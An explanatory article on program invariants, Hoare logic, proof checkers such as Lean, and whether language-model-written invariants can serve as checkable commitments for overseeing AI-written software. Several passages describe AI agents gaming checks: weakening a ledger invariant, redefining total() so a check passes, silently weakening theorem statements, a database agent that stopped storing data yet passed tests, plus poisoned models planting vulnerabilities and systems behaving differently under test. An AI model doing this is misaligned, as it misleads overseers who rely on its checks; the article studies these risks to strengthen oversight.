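# Can language models state and maintain program invariants, and would that make AI-written software safer to oversee?

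## What a program invariant is

A program invariant is a condition on a program's state (the values in its variables and memory at a given moment) that holds every time execution reaches a stated point. In banking software, one invariant might be that no account balance is negative after a deposit, withdrawal or transfer finishes.

The idea is nearly as old as the stored-program computer. Alan Turing presented it in a June 1949 talk in Cambridge, *Checking a large routine*, which Leroy (2021) reproduces in *How can we reason about software?*. Turing began with long addition. A checker who sees only the numbers and their total must redo the whole sum at one sitting, because of the carries. If the person who did the sum also writes down the total of each column, the checker can verify the columns one at a time. Turing proposed that programmers similarly write assertions about the states the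 machine can reach, so that the checker can verify each assertion separately, in any order. Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969 developed this into the logic that program verification is still based on.

Programmers have rarely written such assertions. *ClassInvGen* (Sun, Agashe and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the extra work and the difficulty of writing them. Large language models now write a good deal of code and can write assertions too. If the assertions are good, people and tools might check them instead of reading all the code, and treat them as commitments. How well that can work depends first on what it takes to establish an invariant.

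### Invariants of loops, classes and systems

A loop invariant is a statement that is true before a loop starts and after each pass through it. Suppose a loop scans a list for its largest number and stores the largest one so far in a variable. The invariant is that after *i* passes, the variable holds the largest of the first *i* numbers. When *i* reaches the length of the list, the invariant becomes the loop's goal. Furia, Meyer and Velder (2012), in *Loop invariants*, examined 21 standard algorithms and found that in all of them the invariant is a generalised form of the goal, true of the part of the problem the loop has already dealt with.

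A class bundles data with the operations on it, and a class invariant is a condition on that data that every public operation may assume when it starts and must restore before it ends. Sun and colleagues take an example from the source code of Z3, a widely used automated theorem prover. Z3 contains a doubly linked list, in which each element points to the next one and the previous one. The invariant is that one step forward followed by one step back returns to the same element. During an insertion, the condition is false for a few lines because only some of the pointers have been updated. This is allowed because no other part of the program should see the list in that state.

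Furia and colleagues point out that the life of an object resembles a loop. Creating the object corresponds to initialising the loop, and each later operation corresponds to one pass, so the same reasoning applies to both.

A system invariant covers the whole state of a running system, which may consist of many processes on many machines. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, gives the example of a set of traffic lights, at most one of which may be green. TLA+ is a language for describing such systems precisely. In a distributed database, a similar invariant might be "at most one leader per term", where the leader is the machine that decides the order of updates. In concurrent systems, the state often has to include the point each process has reached in its code, because two processes can cause harm if their steps interleave in an unlucky order.

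### Hoare's rule for loops

A loop may run any number of times, so nobody can check its passes one by one. Hoare's solution was a rule that reduces all of them to one. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation that people now write as {P} S {Q}. It means: if condition P is true before program S runs, and S finishes, then Q is true afterwards. For a loop that repeats S as long as condition B holds, the rule in its usual modern form is

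```
P ⇒ I        {I and B} S {I}        (I and not B) ⇒ Q
-----------------------------------------------------
              {P} while B do S {Q}
```

If the three conditions above the line hold, the statement below it follows. The first condition is that the invariant, I, holds at the start. The second is that if I is true and the loop runs once more, I is true again afterwards. The third is that I, together with the fact that the loop has stopped, implies the goal Q. Hoare's loop rule contains only the second condition, and separate rules about implication supply the other two.

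Hoare's example was a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It sets the remainder r to x and the quotient q to 0. Then, as long as y is no larger than r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The invariant is x = r + y × q. It holds at the start, when r is x and q is 0. It still holds after each pass, because adding 1 to q raises y × q by y, the amount subtracted from r. When the loop ends, r is smaller than y, so the invariant implies that q is the quotient and r is the remainder.

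The proof holds even when y is 0, although the loop then subtracts 0 forever and never ends. This is because the rule covers only what is true *if* the loop ends, as Hoare acknowledged. Proving that it ends takes a second argument, usually that some quantity shrinks on every pass and cannot go below zero. Turing had already used such an argument in his 1949 talk.

### A worked example

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quokka*, illustrate the difference between a true invariant and a useful one with a very small program:

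```
x = 3
repeat any number of times:
    x = x + 7
check that x is not 700
```

The goal is to prove that the final check never fails. The loop may stop after any pass, so we can't infer anything about x from its stopping, and the invariant alone must imply that the check passes.

The statement "x is positive" is an invariant. It holds at the start, since 3 is positive, and each pass preserves it, since a positive number plus 7 is positive. But it is too weak to imply the goal, since 700 is also positive.

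The goal itself, "x is not 700", fails the second condition, although it holds at the start and trivially implies the goal. The second condition has to hold for every value that the invariant allows. The statement "x is not 700" allows 693, even though x never equals 693, and adding 7 to 693 gives 700.

The property "x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7" meets all three conditions, which completes the proof. It holds at the start, when x is 3. If x is 7k + 3 for some whole number k, then x + 7 is 7(k + 1) + 3, which also leaves remainder 3. And x cannot be 700, because 700 is 7 × 100 and leaves remainder 0.

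An invariant is *inductive* if it is true at the start and each step preserves it, assuming only the invariant itself. It is *strong enough* if it implies the property one wants to prove. "x is positive" is inductive but too weak, while "x is not 700" is strong enough but not inductive. *Inferring Loop Invariants using Postconditions* (Furia and Meyer, 2009) gives a shorter example of the second kind, in which a loop starts with x = 1 and flips the sign of x on every pass. The statement "x is at least −1" is always true, but it is not inductive because it allows x = 5, which the next pass would change to −5. Adding "and at most 1" makes it inductive. Proving a true statement often requires finding and proving a stronger one.

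A proof about a program always assumes some model of the machine. The proof above assumes mathematical integers, which have no largest value. An unsigned 32-bit counter returns to zero after 4,294,967,295. The step across that boundary changes the remainder, so the second condition fails, and x equals 700 after 3,681,400,639 passes. Hoare distinguished this wrap-around arithmetic from machines that stop on overflow and machines that stay at the largest value. The remainder invariant holds on both of these other kinds of machine, but on the last kind only because 4,294,967,295 also happens to leave remainder 3.

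### Why finding is harder than checking

No algorithm can determine, for every program and goal, whether a suitable invariant exists. Suppose we add a check that always fails to the end of a program. If the program runs forever, it never reaches the check, and the set of all states it can reach is a suitable invariant (given a language rich enough to describe that set). If the program halts, no suitable invariant exists. An algorithm that could always tell these cases apart could decide whether any program halts. This is the halting problem, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it.

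Restricting the form of the invariant does not remove the difficulty. Many tools look only for polyhedral invariants, which are combinations of linear inequalities such as x + 2y ≤ 10. *On the decidability of the existence of polyhedral invariants in transition systems* (2017) began as an attempt to prove that even this narrower search is undecidable for programs with purely linear arithmetic, but proved it only for programs with some nonlinear arithmetic. Monniaux (September 2026), in *The existence of polyhedral invariants is undecidable for linear systems*, proved the linear case by showing that such programs can encode a two-counter machine, a primitive computer whose halting problem is undecidable. However, Fijalkow, Lefaucheux and colleagues (2019), in *On the Monniaux Problem in Abstract Interpretation*, proved the question decidable for simple linear loops with invariants built from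 unions of polyhedra.

The choice of language matters in small cases too. A polyhedral invariant on the single variable x is an interval. Any interval that contains 3 and is closed under adding 7 also contains 700, so a tool limited to such invariants cannot prove the worked example.

Checking a proposed invariant is easier than finding one. In the worked example, each condition took one line of arithmetic to check. For systems whose state consists of true-or-false variables, *Invariant Inference With Provable Complexity From the Monotone Theory* (2022) describes how to check the conditions with a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. For the second condition, the solver searches for a state that satisfies the invariant and a single step from it to a state that does not. If the solver reports that none exists, every step preserves the invariant.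 Finding an invariant remains hard even with such a solver, as *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference* (2019) notes.

Checking a proposed invariant is often easy, but not always. For ordinary programs, with arithmetic and arrays, a verifier (a program that tries to prove that code satisfies its specification for every permitted input) may run out of time. Furia and Meyer say that success with Boogie, the verifier they used, guarantees correctness, but failure may only reflect the tool's limits. Still, the asymmetry between finding an invariant and checking it explains much of the interest in language models here. A wrong guess leads to a failed check and cannot produce a false proof, so a model that guesses well some of the time is useful, and benchmarks can measure how often it does.

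### Four ways to check an invariant

The least demanding method is a runtime assertion, which evaluates the condition as the program runs and stops the program if the condition is false. Sun and colleagues do this for a self-balancing search tree, whose invariant is that the left and right branches below any node differ in height by at most 1. They wrap every public operation so that the check runs before and after it. This method tests the real code on real data and catches corruption close to its source, but it covers only the states that occur in that run.

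In property-based testing, the programmer writes a general condition, and a tool tests it on many randomly chosen inputs. Keles (2026), in *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*, gives the example that adding any two numbers should give the same result in either order. The test covers only the inputs the tool chose, though there may be millions of them.

A model checker explores every state that a system can reach, including every order in which its processes might take their steps. To make that feasible, engineers usually give it a simplified, finite description of the system, with three machines instead of three thousand, for example. The check covers every reachable state of that description, but the description may not match the code.

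A proof covers every input and every execution that the specification allows, even if there are infinitely many. It still depends on assumptions about the software and hardware that the program uses. Hoare wrote that people could rely greatly on a program's results once the program, its compiler and the hardware had all been proved correct.

Wayne compared tests with a model checker on one small bug in a post for Antithesis (2026), which sells simulation testing and employs Wayne. Two threads each look at a shared counter and add 1 if it is zero. The counter should end at 1, and an assertion checking this held in 100,000 runs with both threads on one processor. Wayne then described the program in TLA+. The model checker first confirmed the property, because the description treated looking and adding as a single step that nothing could interrupt. After Wayne split it into two steps, the model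 checker found the fault: both threads can see zero before either adds. The bug appeared 8 times in a further 6 million runs of the real program. The 100,000 successful runs were therefore weak evidence that the program was correct, and so was the model checker's first complete search, because the model it searched did not match the program.

People have usually chosen among these methods by how much effort they take. Helwer (2026), in *The changing role of finite-state model checking*, estimates that model checking used to give roughly 80% of the confidence of a full proof for 20% of the effort, and doubts that this still holds. Proofs about systems tend to need many tedious steps but little deep reasoning, and automated provers improved greatly at such work in the summer of 2026. People can now pay a company to generate a proof by machine, with a decent chance of success, though no human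 will be able to follow it.

Tests can also suggest invariants. A tool called Daikon runs a program, records the values of its variables, and reports which conditions from a stock of templates held in every run. A reported condition may not be an invariant, because the runs are only a sample. Suppose the tests for the worked example never go round the loop more than 20 times. Then "x is at most 143" holds in every test, but a 21st pass would make x 150. Sun and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the test cases. Daikon therefore produces candidate invariants, which still need checking by other means.

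### Safety and liveness

In verification, a safety property is a claim that something bad never happens, and every invariant is a safety property. A liveness property is a claim that something good eventually happens, for example that the machines will agree on a leader after an election. A safety violation can be traced to a specific moment, such as when two traffic lights that should never be green together both turn green. No finite wait can prove that a light will never turn green, because it may still do so later.

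Invariants therefore leave out much of what a program should do. A junction where every light stays red forever satisfies "at most one green", and a payment program that refuses all payments keeps every balance above zero. Wayne lists other properties that are not invariants. These include statistical properties, such as a limit on the response time of 95% of requests, and properties that compare two runs, such as "energy-saving mode never uses more power than normal mode".

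In discussions of AI, "safety property" can also mean any feature that makes an AI system less likely to do harm. The remainder invariant in the worked example is a safety property only in the formal sense. "The agent never sends data to an address outside the company" could be one in both senses, if someone can define "data" and "outside" in terms of the program's state.

### Four abilities

Handling invariants involves four abilities, and a language model may have some of them without the others.

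The first is stating an invariant, which means writing down a true condition that matters. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) separates universal rules, such as memory safety, from rules specific to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". A programming language can enforce many of the universal rules for every program written in it. The specific rules have to come from understanding what the program is for, and the code is a poor guide to that. Furia and Meyer call this difficulty the Assertion Inference Paradox. If the specification comes from the implementation, the proof will succeed without showing that the implementation is right, because any bug in the code has become part of the specification. They don't see this problem with inferring loop invariants, which serve only to prove a goal that someone has stated independently.

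Proving a given goal usually involves finding further invariants that are inductive and strong enough to imply it, like the remainder condition, and getting a verifier to accept the result. A model that excels at this may still be poor at choosing goals, because proof exercises supply the goal.

Documenting an invariant means recording it clearly where the next reader will find it, preferably in executable form. Hoare thought the most rigorous way to describe a subroutine's purpose and the conditions for its proper use was to write assertions about its variables before and after it runs. If a model works out an invariant but doesn't write it into the code, whoever edits the code next won't have it.

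Maintaining an invariant means keeping it true, and the record of it accurate, as the code changes. Hoare expected proofs to help with this in practice, since a programmer could safely replace any subroutine with another that satisfies the same stated conditions. In the worked example, if someone changes the 7 in the loop to a 5, x still never equals 700, but the recorded invariant is false after one pass. The proof then needs a new invariant, that x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5. If someone instead changes the 7 to 17, x equals 700 on the 41st pass, so no new invariant can help and the change has to be undone.

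## What makes a stated invariant a checkable commitment

A written invariant restrains later changes only if breaking it has a consequence. A *checkable commitment* is an invariant that people fix in advance, that tools check on every change, and that the author of the code cannot alter alone. The theoretical case for overseeing AI-written software this way rests on proofs being easier to check than to find. If checking a proof takes little effort and does not require trusting its author, a language model can write it.

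### The argument from cheap checking

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that for most software, bugs cost less than the proofs that would remove them. seL4, the core of an operating system, had 8,700 lines of C code in 2009. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of code. Language models make proofs cheaper to write, and Kleppmann thinks the task suits them unusually well because their mistakes do little harm. If a model invents a step, the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

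Checking a proof takes little compute because it does not repeat the search for the proof. A proof assistant such as Lean stores the finished proof in full detail, and a small program, the kernel, confirms that every step follows from fixed rules. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that one kernel checks the whole of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds on eight threads. According to Lean's *Checker "kiota"*, an independent kernel of that name takes 36.8 minutes for Mathlib, but only 2.78 minutes for the proofs about Cedar, Amazon's engine for deciding who may access what. A team could run a check of that length on every change.

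An earlier essay, *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026), recommends a kernel of a few thousand lines, few enough to audit completely, with everything else, including the AI, outside the trust boundary. The verifier should also be open source and independent of the company that supplies the AI, because a vendor of both would have a conflict of interest. De Moura is concerned about attackers as well as accidents. Someone who poisons a model's training data might get it to plant subtle vulnerabilities. The attacker could study the test suite to make sure that the tests miss these vulnerabilities, whereas a proof covers every input.

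Some verifiers offer a less dependable check. Tools such as Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, pass each problem to an automatic solver, which searches for a proof from scratch each time. De Moura warns that such proofs often break after the solver is updated, or after a developer rewords a specification without changing its meaning. A team that relied on them would get false alarms and would have to tell them apart from real violations.

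*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues that formal specifications are the only scalable way left to check that AI-written code does what the user wanted. AI produces code faster than people can review it, and many developers now accept it unread. Bugs are hard to spot because the code looks right, compiles and often passes a few tests. The specifications need not be complete, and they range from single tests, through assertions that run with the program and logical conditions for a verifier, to specialised languages from which a tool can generate the code. Lahiri argues that one well-chosen class invariant can replace hundreds of specifications of individual functions, which leaves a reviewer far less to read.

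### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) had earlier set out a programme that applied the same reasoning to AI systems themselves. It defined a guaranteed safe system by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to.

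Their main argument was that testing cannot give high confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. They compared this to bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

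Dalrymple and colleagues used "safety" broadly to mean the most important requirements on an AI system, which made their programme very demanding. Proving that an AI never takes an action likely to harm a human requires a model of the relevant part of the world and formal definitions of harm and causation, neither of which, they acknowledged, is easy to define in general. Program invariants require much less, because the world model only has to describe the programming language and the machine, and the specification can be about account balances.

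*Vericoding* is a name for this narrower plan. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a process in which a human writes the specification, an AI writes the code and the proof, and a small proof checker confirms the result. The guarantee covers the program, not the AI that wrote it. A ledger program with such a proof stays correct whatever the model's aims were, but the proof doesn't limit what the model does elsewhere.

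### A ledger with two invariants

Suppose a payment service has two accounts and two invariants:

```
shop = 100        customer = 50

Conservation:     shop + customer = 150
No overdraft:     shop ≥ 0 and customer ≥ 0
```

Someone asks an AI agent to add refunds, and the agent writes an operation that adds 30 to the customer's balance without subtracting it from another balance. The balances become 100 and 80, so the total rises from 150 to 180 and the check fails. A reviewer can learn from the failed check that the refund code creates money, without having to read the code.

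The proper fix is to take the refund from the shop. For a refund of *r*, the new total is (shop − *r*) + (customer + *r*), which equals the old total whatever *r* is. A refund of 30 now leaves 70 and 80. To satisfy the overdraft rule, the code must also refuse any refund larger than the shop's balance, since a refund of 120 would leave the shop with −20. It must refuse negative amounts too, since a refund of −60 would leave the customer with −10. A test with a refund of 30 would not reveal that either check was missing, but a verifier that covers every value of *r* would.

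The agent could instead leave the faulty refund alone and change the conservation rule to "the total is at least 150". The check now passes, since 180 is at least 150. The new rule is also inductive, because a refund that only adds money can't lower the total. A verifier can therefore produce a valid proof that the rule will always hold, even though the service can create unlimited money.

The agent could also restore the original invariants and write a service that refuses every transfer and refund. The balances would then stay at 100 and 50, and both invariants would hold. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) mentions a similar case in practice, where a coding agent made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the result still passed the tests.

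The value of a passing check therefore depends on several conditions. The checker must be sound, and the statement must be faithful and not vacuous. A proof must link the model to the deployed code. The statements must cover what matters, and the author of the code must not be able to change them alone.

### A sound checker

A checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Lean's kernel failed this requirement in July 2026, when it accepted Ramana Kumar's AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a missing check. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of "False", from which any statement follows. The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in a different language, by exploiting a second,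 unrelated bug.

Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report. But Lean's release notes describe another bug that let a bogus proof pass both the official kernel and nanoda, so checking with a second kernel helps but doesn't guarantee that a proof is valid.

Triggering the July bug required code that bypassed Lean's normal front end, so an honest author would have been unlikely to do it. But people overseeing AI cannot assume that the author is honest. Lean's reference manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead the user, and recommends its strictest checks for high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI".

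By October, Lean shipped with four additional kernels. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche that would let it accept a contradiction, provided that the underlying set theory is consistent and the compiler and runtime work correctly. To guard against compiler and runtime faults, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. This is in slight tension with de Moura's demand for independence from the AI vendor, since Claude may now have written both a program and one of the kernels that check it. However, the official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, and users can run all the kernels on the same development.

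The *trusted base* of a guarantee is everything it depends on that nobody has proved. For a Lean theorem, it includes Lean's logic, the kernels, the operating system and hardware they run on, and the wording of the theorem, but not the AI that wrote the proof. For a running program, it usually also includes a compiler, supporting libraries and a model of the machine.

### A faithful statement that is not vacuous

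A specification is faithful if it means what its author or user intended. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the user may want to keep one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or to remove every number that is repeated, which gives [1, 3, 4]. A verifier can prove either version of the program correct against the matching specification, but only the user can say which specification is right.

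When a language model writes the formal model of the code, the specification and the proof, and nobody reviews the first two, a valid proof may be about the wrong thing. The formal model may not match the code, and the specification may not match what the developers intended. Runtime Verification, a formal verification company, raised this objection after Boris Cherny of Anthropic described using Claude to formalise the code of a developer toolkit. That exercise led to 16 code changes that fixed bugs. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) accept that the bugs were real but deny that such an exercise shows whether the code is correct.

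The second problem is at its worst when a specification is *vacuous*, meaning that it holds trivially. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from a benchmark by Cornish and colleagues, which supplied the deliberately false step that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, since adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. An AI system translated the step into Lean but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an assumption that can never hold, so the false claim became provable. In the ledger, "if the total is 200, every refund is correct" would be vacuous in the same way, because the total is never 200.

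A specification can also demand too little, even when its assumptions are satisfiable. Lahiri describes one that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required the result to contain only elements that occur in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", yet a program that always returns the empty list satisfies it. The corrected specification also requires the result to contain every common element.

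Lahiri proposes two measurements that can expose such gaps before anyone writes the code. A specification is sound for a set of tests if it accepts every correct output. Its completeness is the share of deliberately corrupted outputs that it rejects. The table applies both measurements to a refund of 30 in the ledger, with four wrong results. No balance is negative in any row, so the overdraft rule makes no difference.

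| Shop and customer after the refund | "Total is 150" | "Total is at least 150" | "Total is 150 and the customer gains 30" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 and 80 (correct) | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| 100 and 80 (shop not charged) | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| 70 and 50 (customer not paid) | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| 100 and 50 (nothing happens) | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| 130 and 20 (money goes the wrong way) | accepts | accepts | rejects |
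| Wrong results rejected | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

All three specifications are sound on this one test, but they differ in how many mistakes they catch. The best one adds a postcondition, a statement of what the operation must achieve, because the invariant alone cannot require the refund to happen. The scores also depend on which wrong results someone thought to include, and Lahiri notes that these should resemble the mistakes that people and AI systems make.

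Lahiri also proposes asking the user about concrete cases. The tool TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks the user which output is right. For example, if the program should return the common elements of two lists, the user has to say whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. Answering takes no knowledge of logic, and the questions draw the user's attention to ambiguities in the request.

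*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem. It also gives examples of Lean code that compiled but did not match the text it came from. Kleppmann expects AI to help translate between formal and natural language, and considers the risk of losing subtleties manageable.

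The two positions are compatible because the impossibility result only rules out a method that works for every text. A person can still read "shop + customer = 150" and agree with it. The risk that a specification doesn't mean what was intended grows with its length and the number of definitions behind it, and on benchmarks, models often write formal statements that compile but have this flaw. This is a reason to prefer a few short invariants to a long specification that nobody will read closely.

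### A proved link between the model and the code

The small program that starts with x = 3 and repeatedly adds 7 shows how a correct proof can mislead. Its proof assumes unlimited integers, and an unsigned 32-bit x does eventually reach 700. Each time x wraps round, it loses 4,294,967,296, which leaves remainder 4 when divided by 7, so the remainder of x changes:

```
Wraps so far:      0   1   2   3   4   5   6
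Remainder of x:    3   6   2   5   1   4   0
```

Since 700 leaves remainder 0 when divided by 7, x cannot equal 700 before the sixth wrap. That wrap takes x to 0, and 100 passes later x is 700. A verifier that models 32-bit arithmetic would reject the invariant. The proof would hold if the program stopped the loop before the first wrap, after at most 613,566,756 passes.

A wrap of this kind was found in code that a proved program relied on. lean-zip is an AI-written compression library in Lean, with a proof that decompressing compressed data returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent attacked a copy of it for about 19 hours with tools that generate hostile inputs. The agent found a fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store *n* bytes, the runtime requested a block of *n* +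 24 bytes. If *n* was the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped round to 23, and the program could then write far beyond the end of the block. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this. The proofs about lean-zip assumed that the runtime was correct.

Hardware can depart from its model too. Coopersmith (2026), in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, points to Spectre and Meltdown, two security flaws that arose because processors behaved differently from people's models of them, and that formal proofs did not protect against.

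These gaps exist even when experts write the formal model. Tolmach and Klaus worry more about a language model that reads a program and writes a description of it in Lean or TLA+. The description is an interpretation, and it may leave out an error path without affecting the proofs. In one example they cite, an AI-written description of ZooKeeper, a coordination service for distributed systems, kept received votes in a set, so old votes stayed there, whereas the real code overwrites them.

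They regard this as an engineering problem with known remedies. The most thorough is mechanical translation, in which a program converts the code into a formal model according to a precise definition of the programming language. Engineers can prove such a translator correct by showing that it handles each language construct properly, then extending the result to whole programs by induction on their structure. Correcting a bug in one rule corrects every translation that used the rule. For the x = 3 program, a translator that follows C's definition of unsigned numbers would include the wrap-around automatically.

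Differential testing takes less work. A tool runs the model and the real program on the same generated inputs and compares the results. This can reveal a discrepancy but can't prove that there is none, and whether it finds one depends heavily on the inputs chosen. Comparing the first million passes of the x = 3 loop would find no difference, but comparing a single pass starting from 4,294,967,295 would.

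Runtime Verification has combined such methods on a Linux kernel video driver component that had two memory bugs of the same type sixteen years apart. The plan was to rewrite the component in Rust, show that the Rust version behaves like the original, and then prove that the Rust version is free of that type of bug.

For a distributed protocol, a simplified model may be more useful than a line-by-line translation of the code. The engineers must then give a refinement argument, which shows that the model represents every relevant behaviour of the implementation. Tolmach and Klaus say that AI formalisation tends to skip this step.

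Even if a model of the source code is faithful, the compiler must still be trusted to translate that code correctly. In the workflow that *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) proposes, a compiler with its own proof of correctness removes the need for this trust. Another option is to prove the property directly for the compiled code. Both approaches still require trusting the hardware.

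### Coverage of what matters

The attack on lean-zip is also good evidence of what proofs can achieve where they apply. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory faults in the library's Lean code. Apart from the runtime fault, it found one bug in lean-zip itself, in the ZIP archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about. The reader used the file size declared in the archive without checking it, so a tiny archive with a declared file size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

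A proof guarantees only the stated property, even for the code it covers. lean-zip's main theorem applies only to data smaller than one gibibyte, and the plain-language requirement does not mention this limit, as a talk summary from AI Engineer notes. The same equation would also hold for a useless "compressor" and "decompressor" that both returned their input unchanged.

De Moura gives the harder example of a cryptographic library that computes every answer correctly but takes slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, which lets an attacker work out the key. A specification of the right answers won't catch this. Someone has to know about the danger and state a separate requirement about timing.

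People may also disagree about what a proof covers. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in three cryptographic libraries. CE Labs, which makes the libraries, replied that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. An outsider who had seen only the word "verified" could not have known which parts of the libraries it covered. A commitment should therefore list the components, inputs and properties it covers.

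### Control over the statement

De Moura writes that "a proof cannot be gamed", because it covers all inputs. This holds once the statement is fixed, but an agent allowed to edit the statement can weaken it, as in the ledger. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that language models sometimes do this silently to make a theorem easier to prove.

Lean's comparator tool separates stating a theorem from proving it. A person writes the theorem in a trusted "challenge" file, and the AI submits a solution. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox so that malicious code cannot interfere with the check. According to Lean's documentation, it then guarantees that the solution proves the same statement as the challenge, uses only permitted axioms, and passes the kernel. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so if any axiom were permitted, an agent could declare the goal itself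 to be one. These safeguards still depend on a sound kernel, and according to Lean's July 2026 release note, an attacker could exploit the Collatz bug even through comparator.

Locking an invariant's text is not enough if the agent can change what its words mean. Suppose the ledger's rule is "total() = 150", and the agent edits total() so that it ignores refunds. The invariant's text is unchanged, and the check passes while the customer's balance grows. Lean's manual tells users who doubt a theorem to examine all the definitions it refers to, and any special notation. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, similarly calls a Lean check an important signal but says that people need to run some tests on AI-generated code before relying on it. In many cases nobody has run such tests systematically, including for the 722 mathematics papers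 that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% of which came with Lean code.

Sometimes the invariant should change. If the payment service starts to accept deposits, "the total is 150" should become "the total equals 150 plus all deposits minus all withdrawals". A verifier cannot distinguish this amendment from the change to "at least 150", because the new code satisfies the new rule in both cases. Telling them apart requires knowing what the service is for.

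Someone therefore needs the authority to decide. De Moura observes that a specification for a voting system or a medical device encodes values as well as logic, and that writing it formally lets people inspect the choice but doesn't settle it. Dalrymple and colleagues wanted collective deliberation to set the acceptable risks for AI systems. A simpler arrangement would do for the ledger. The agent may rewrite the refund code freely, but a person responsible for the accounts must approve any change to the two invariants, or to the definitions they use, before it takes effect.

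## Benchmarks where the model must find the invariant that proves a given property

Many benchmarks give a language model a program and a property, and the model must find an invariant that proves the property. For the small program that starts with x = 3 and repeatedly adds 7, the model would be given the code and the check that x is not 700, and would have to supply the invariant "x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7". A verifier checks each answer, so researchers can score thousands of answers without judging any by hand.

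The scores measure how well a model can prove a property it is given, so they don't show how well it chooses what to prove. In the payment ledger, for example, such a benchmark would supply the rule that the total stays at 150.

### From matching answers to checking proofs

The earliest of these evaluations, by Pei and colleagues in 2023, compared models' invariants with those that Daikon had inferred from test runs, without using a verifier. Wei and colleagues object that Daikon's invariants may be false outside those runs. A direct comparison can also mark "a ≥ 1" wrong because Daikon reported "a > 0", although the two mean the same for whole numbers. Nor does it test whether an invariant is strong enough to prove a given property.

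Later tools checked the models' guesses with solvers, and also filtered, added to or recombined them. Loopy gathers many guesses and filters them with a version of Houdini, an older algorithm that discards failing candidates until the remaining ones pass together. Lemur asks the model for more invariants when a check times out, and backtracks when an attempt fails. LaM4Inv breaks guesses into parts, keeps those not ruled out by a search of the program's first steps, and recombines them. Clause2Inv asks the model only for simple conditions, such as "x ≤ n", and searches for a combination that works.

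It was hard to tell how much these tools gained from the language model. Wei and colleagues ran UAutomizer, a leading verifier that looks for invariants without a language model, on the tools' own test programs. LaM4Inv solved 144 of its 316 programs in ten seconds and 299 in ten minutes, while UAutomizer solved 299 in ten seconds. In ten minutes, Loopy solved 403 of its 469 programs and UAutomizer solved 413. Only Lemur did better than UAutomizer, solving 19 of its 47 programs while UAutomizer solved none, but Lemur's developers had picked programs that UAutomizer could not solve in ten minutes.

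### Quokka's two queries

Wei and colleagues built a simpler system, Quokka, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 (an earlier version had the name InvBench). It does not repair or recombine guesses. The model reads a C program with numbered lines and returns a single answer, consisting of a place in the program and a condition that should hold there. A syntax check rejects any condition that would change the program's state, such as `a += 1`. Quokka then runs two verifier queries in parallel:

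- Does the condition hold every time execution reaches that place?
- If we assume that it does, does the program's final check always pass?

For the second query, Quokka inserts an "assume" statement, which ends any run in which its condition is false. The verifier answers each query with yes or no, or stops without an answer.

| Is the condition an invariant? | Does the goal hold if we assume it? | Verdict |
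|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Goal proved |
| Any answer | No | Goal refuted |
| Yes | Verifier gives up | Inconclusive |
| No, or verifier gives up | Yes, or verifier gives up | Inconclusive |

The two conclusive verdicts are correct if the verifier's definite answers are. If the condition is true in every run, the "assume" statement doesn't end any run early, so a proof that relies on the assumption covers every run. If the goal fails under the assumption, the failing run also exists in the original program, because assumptions can remove runs but not add them. A refutation is therefore valid even when the model's condition is false.

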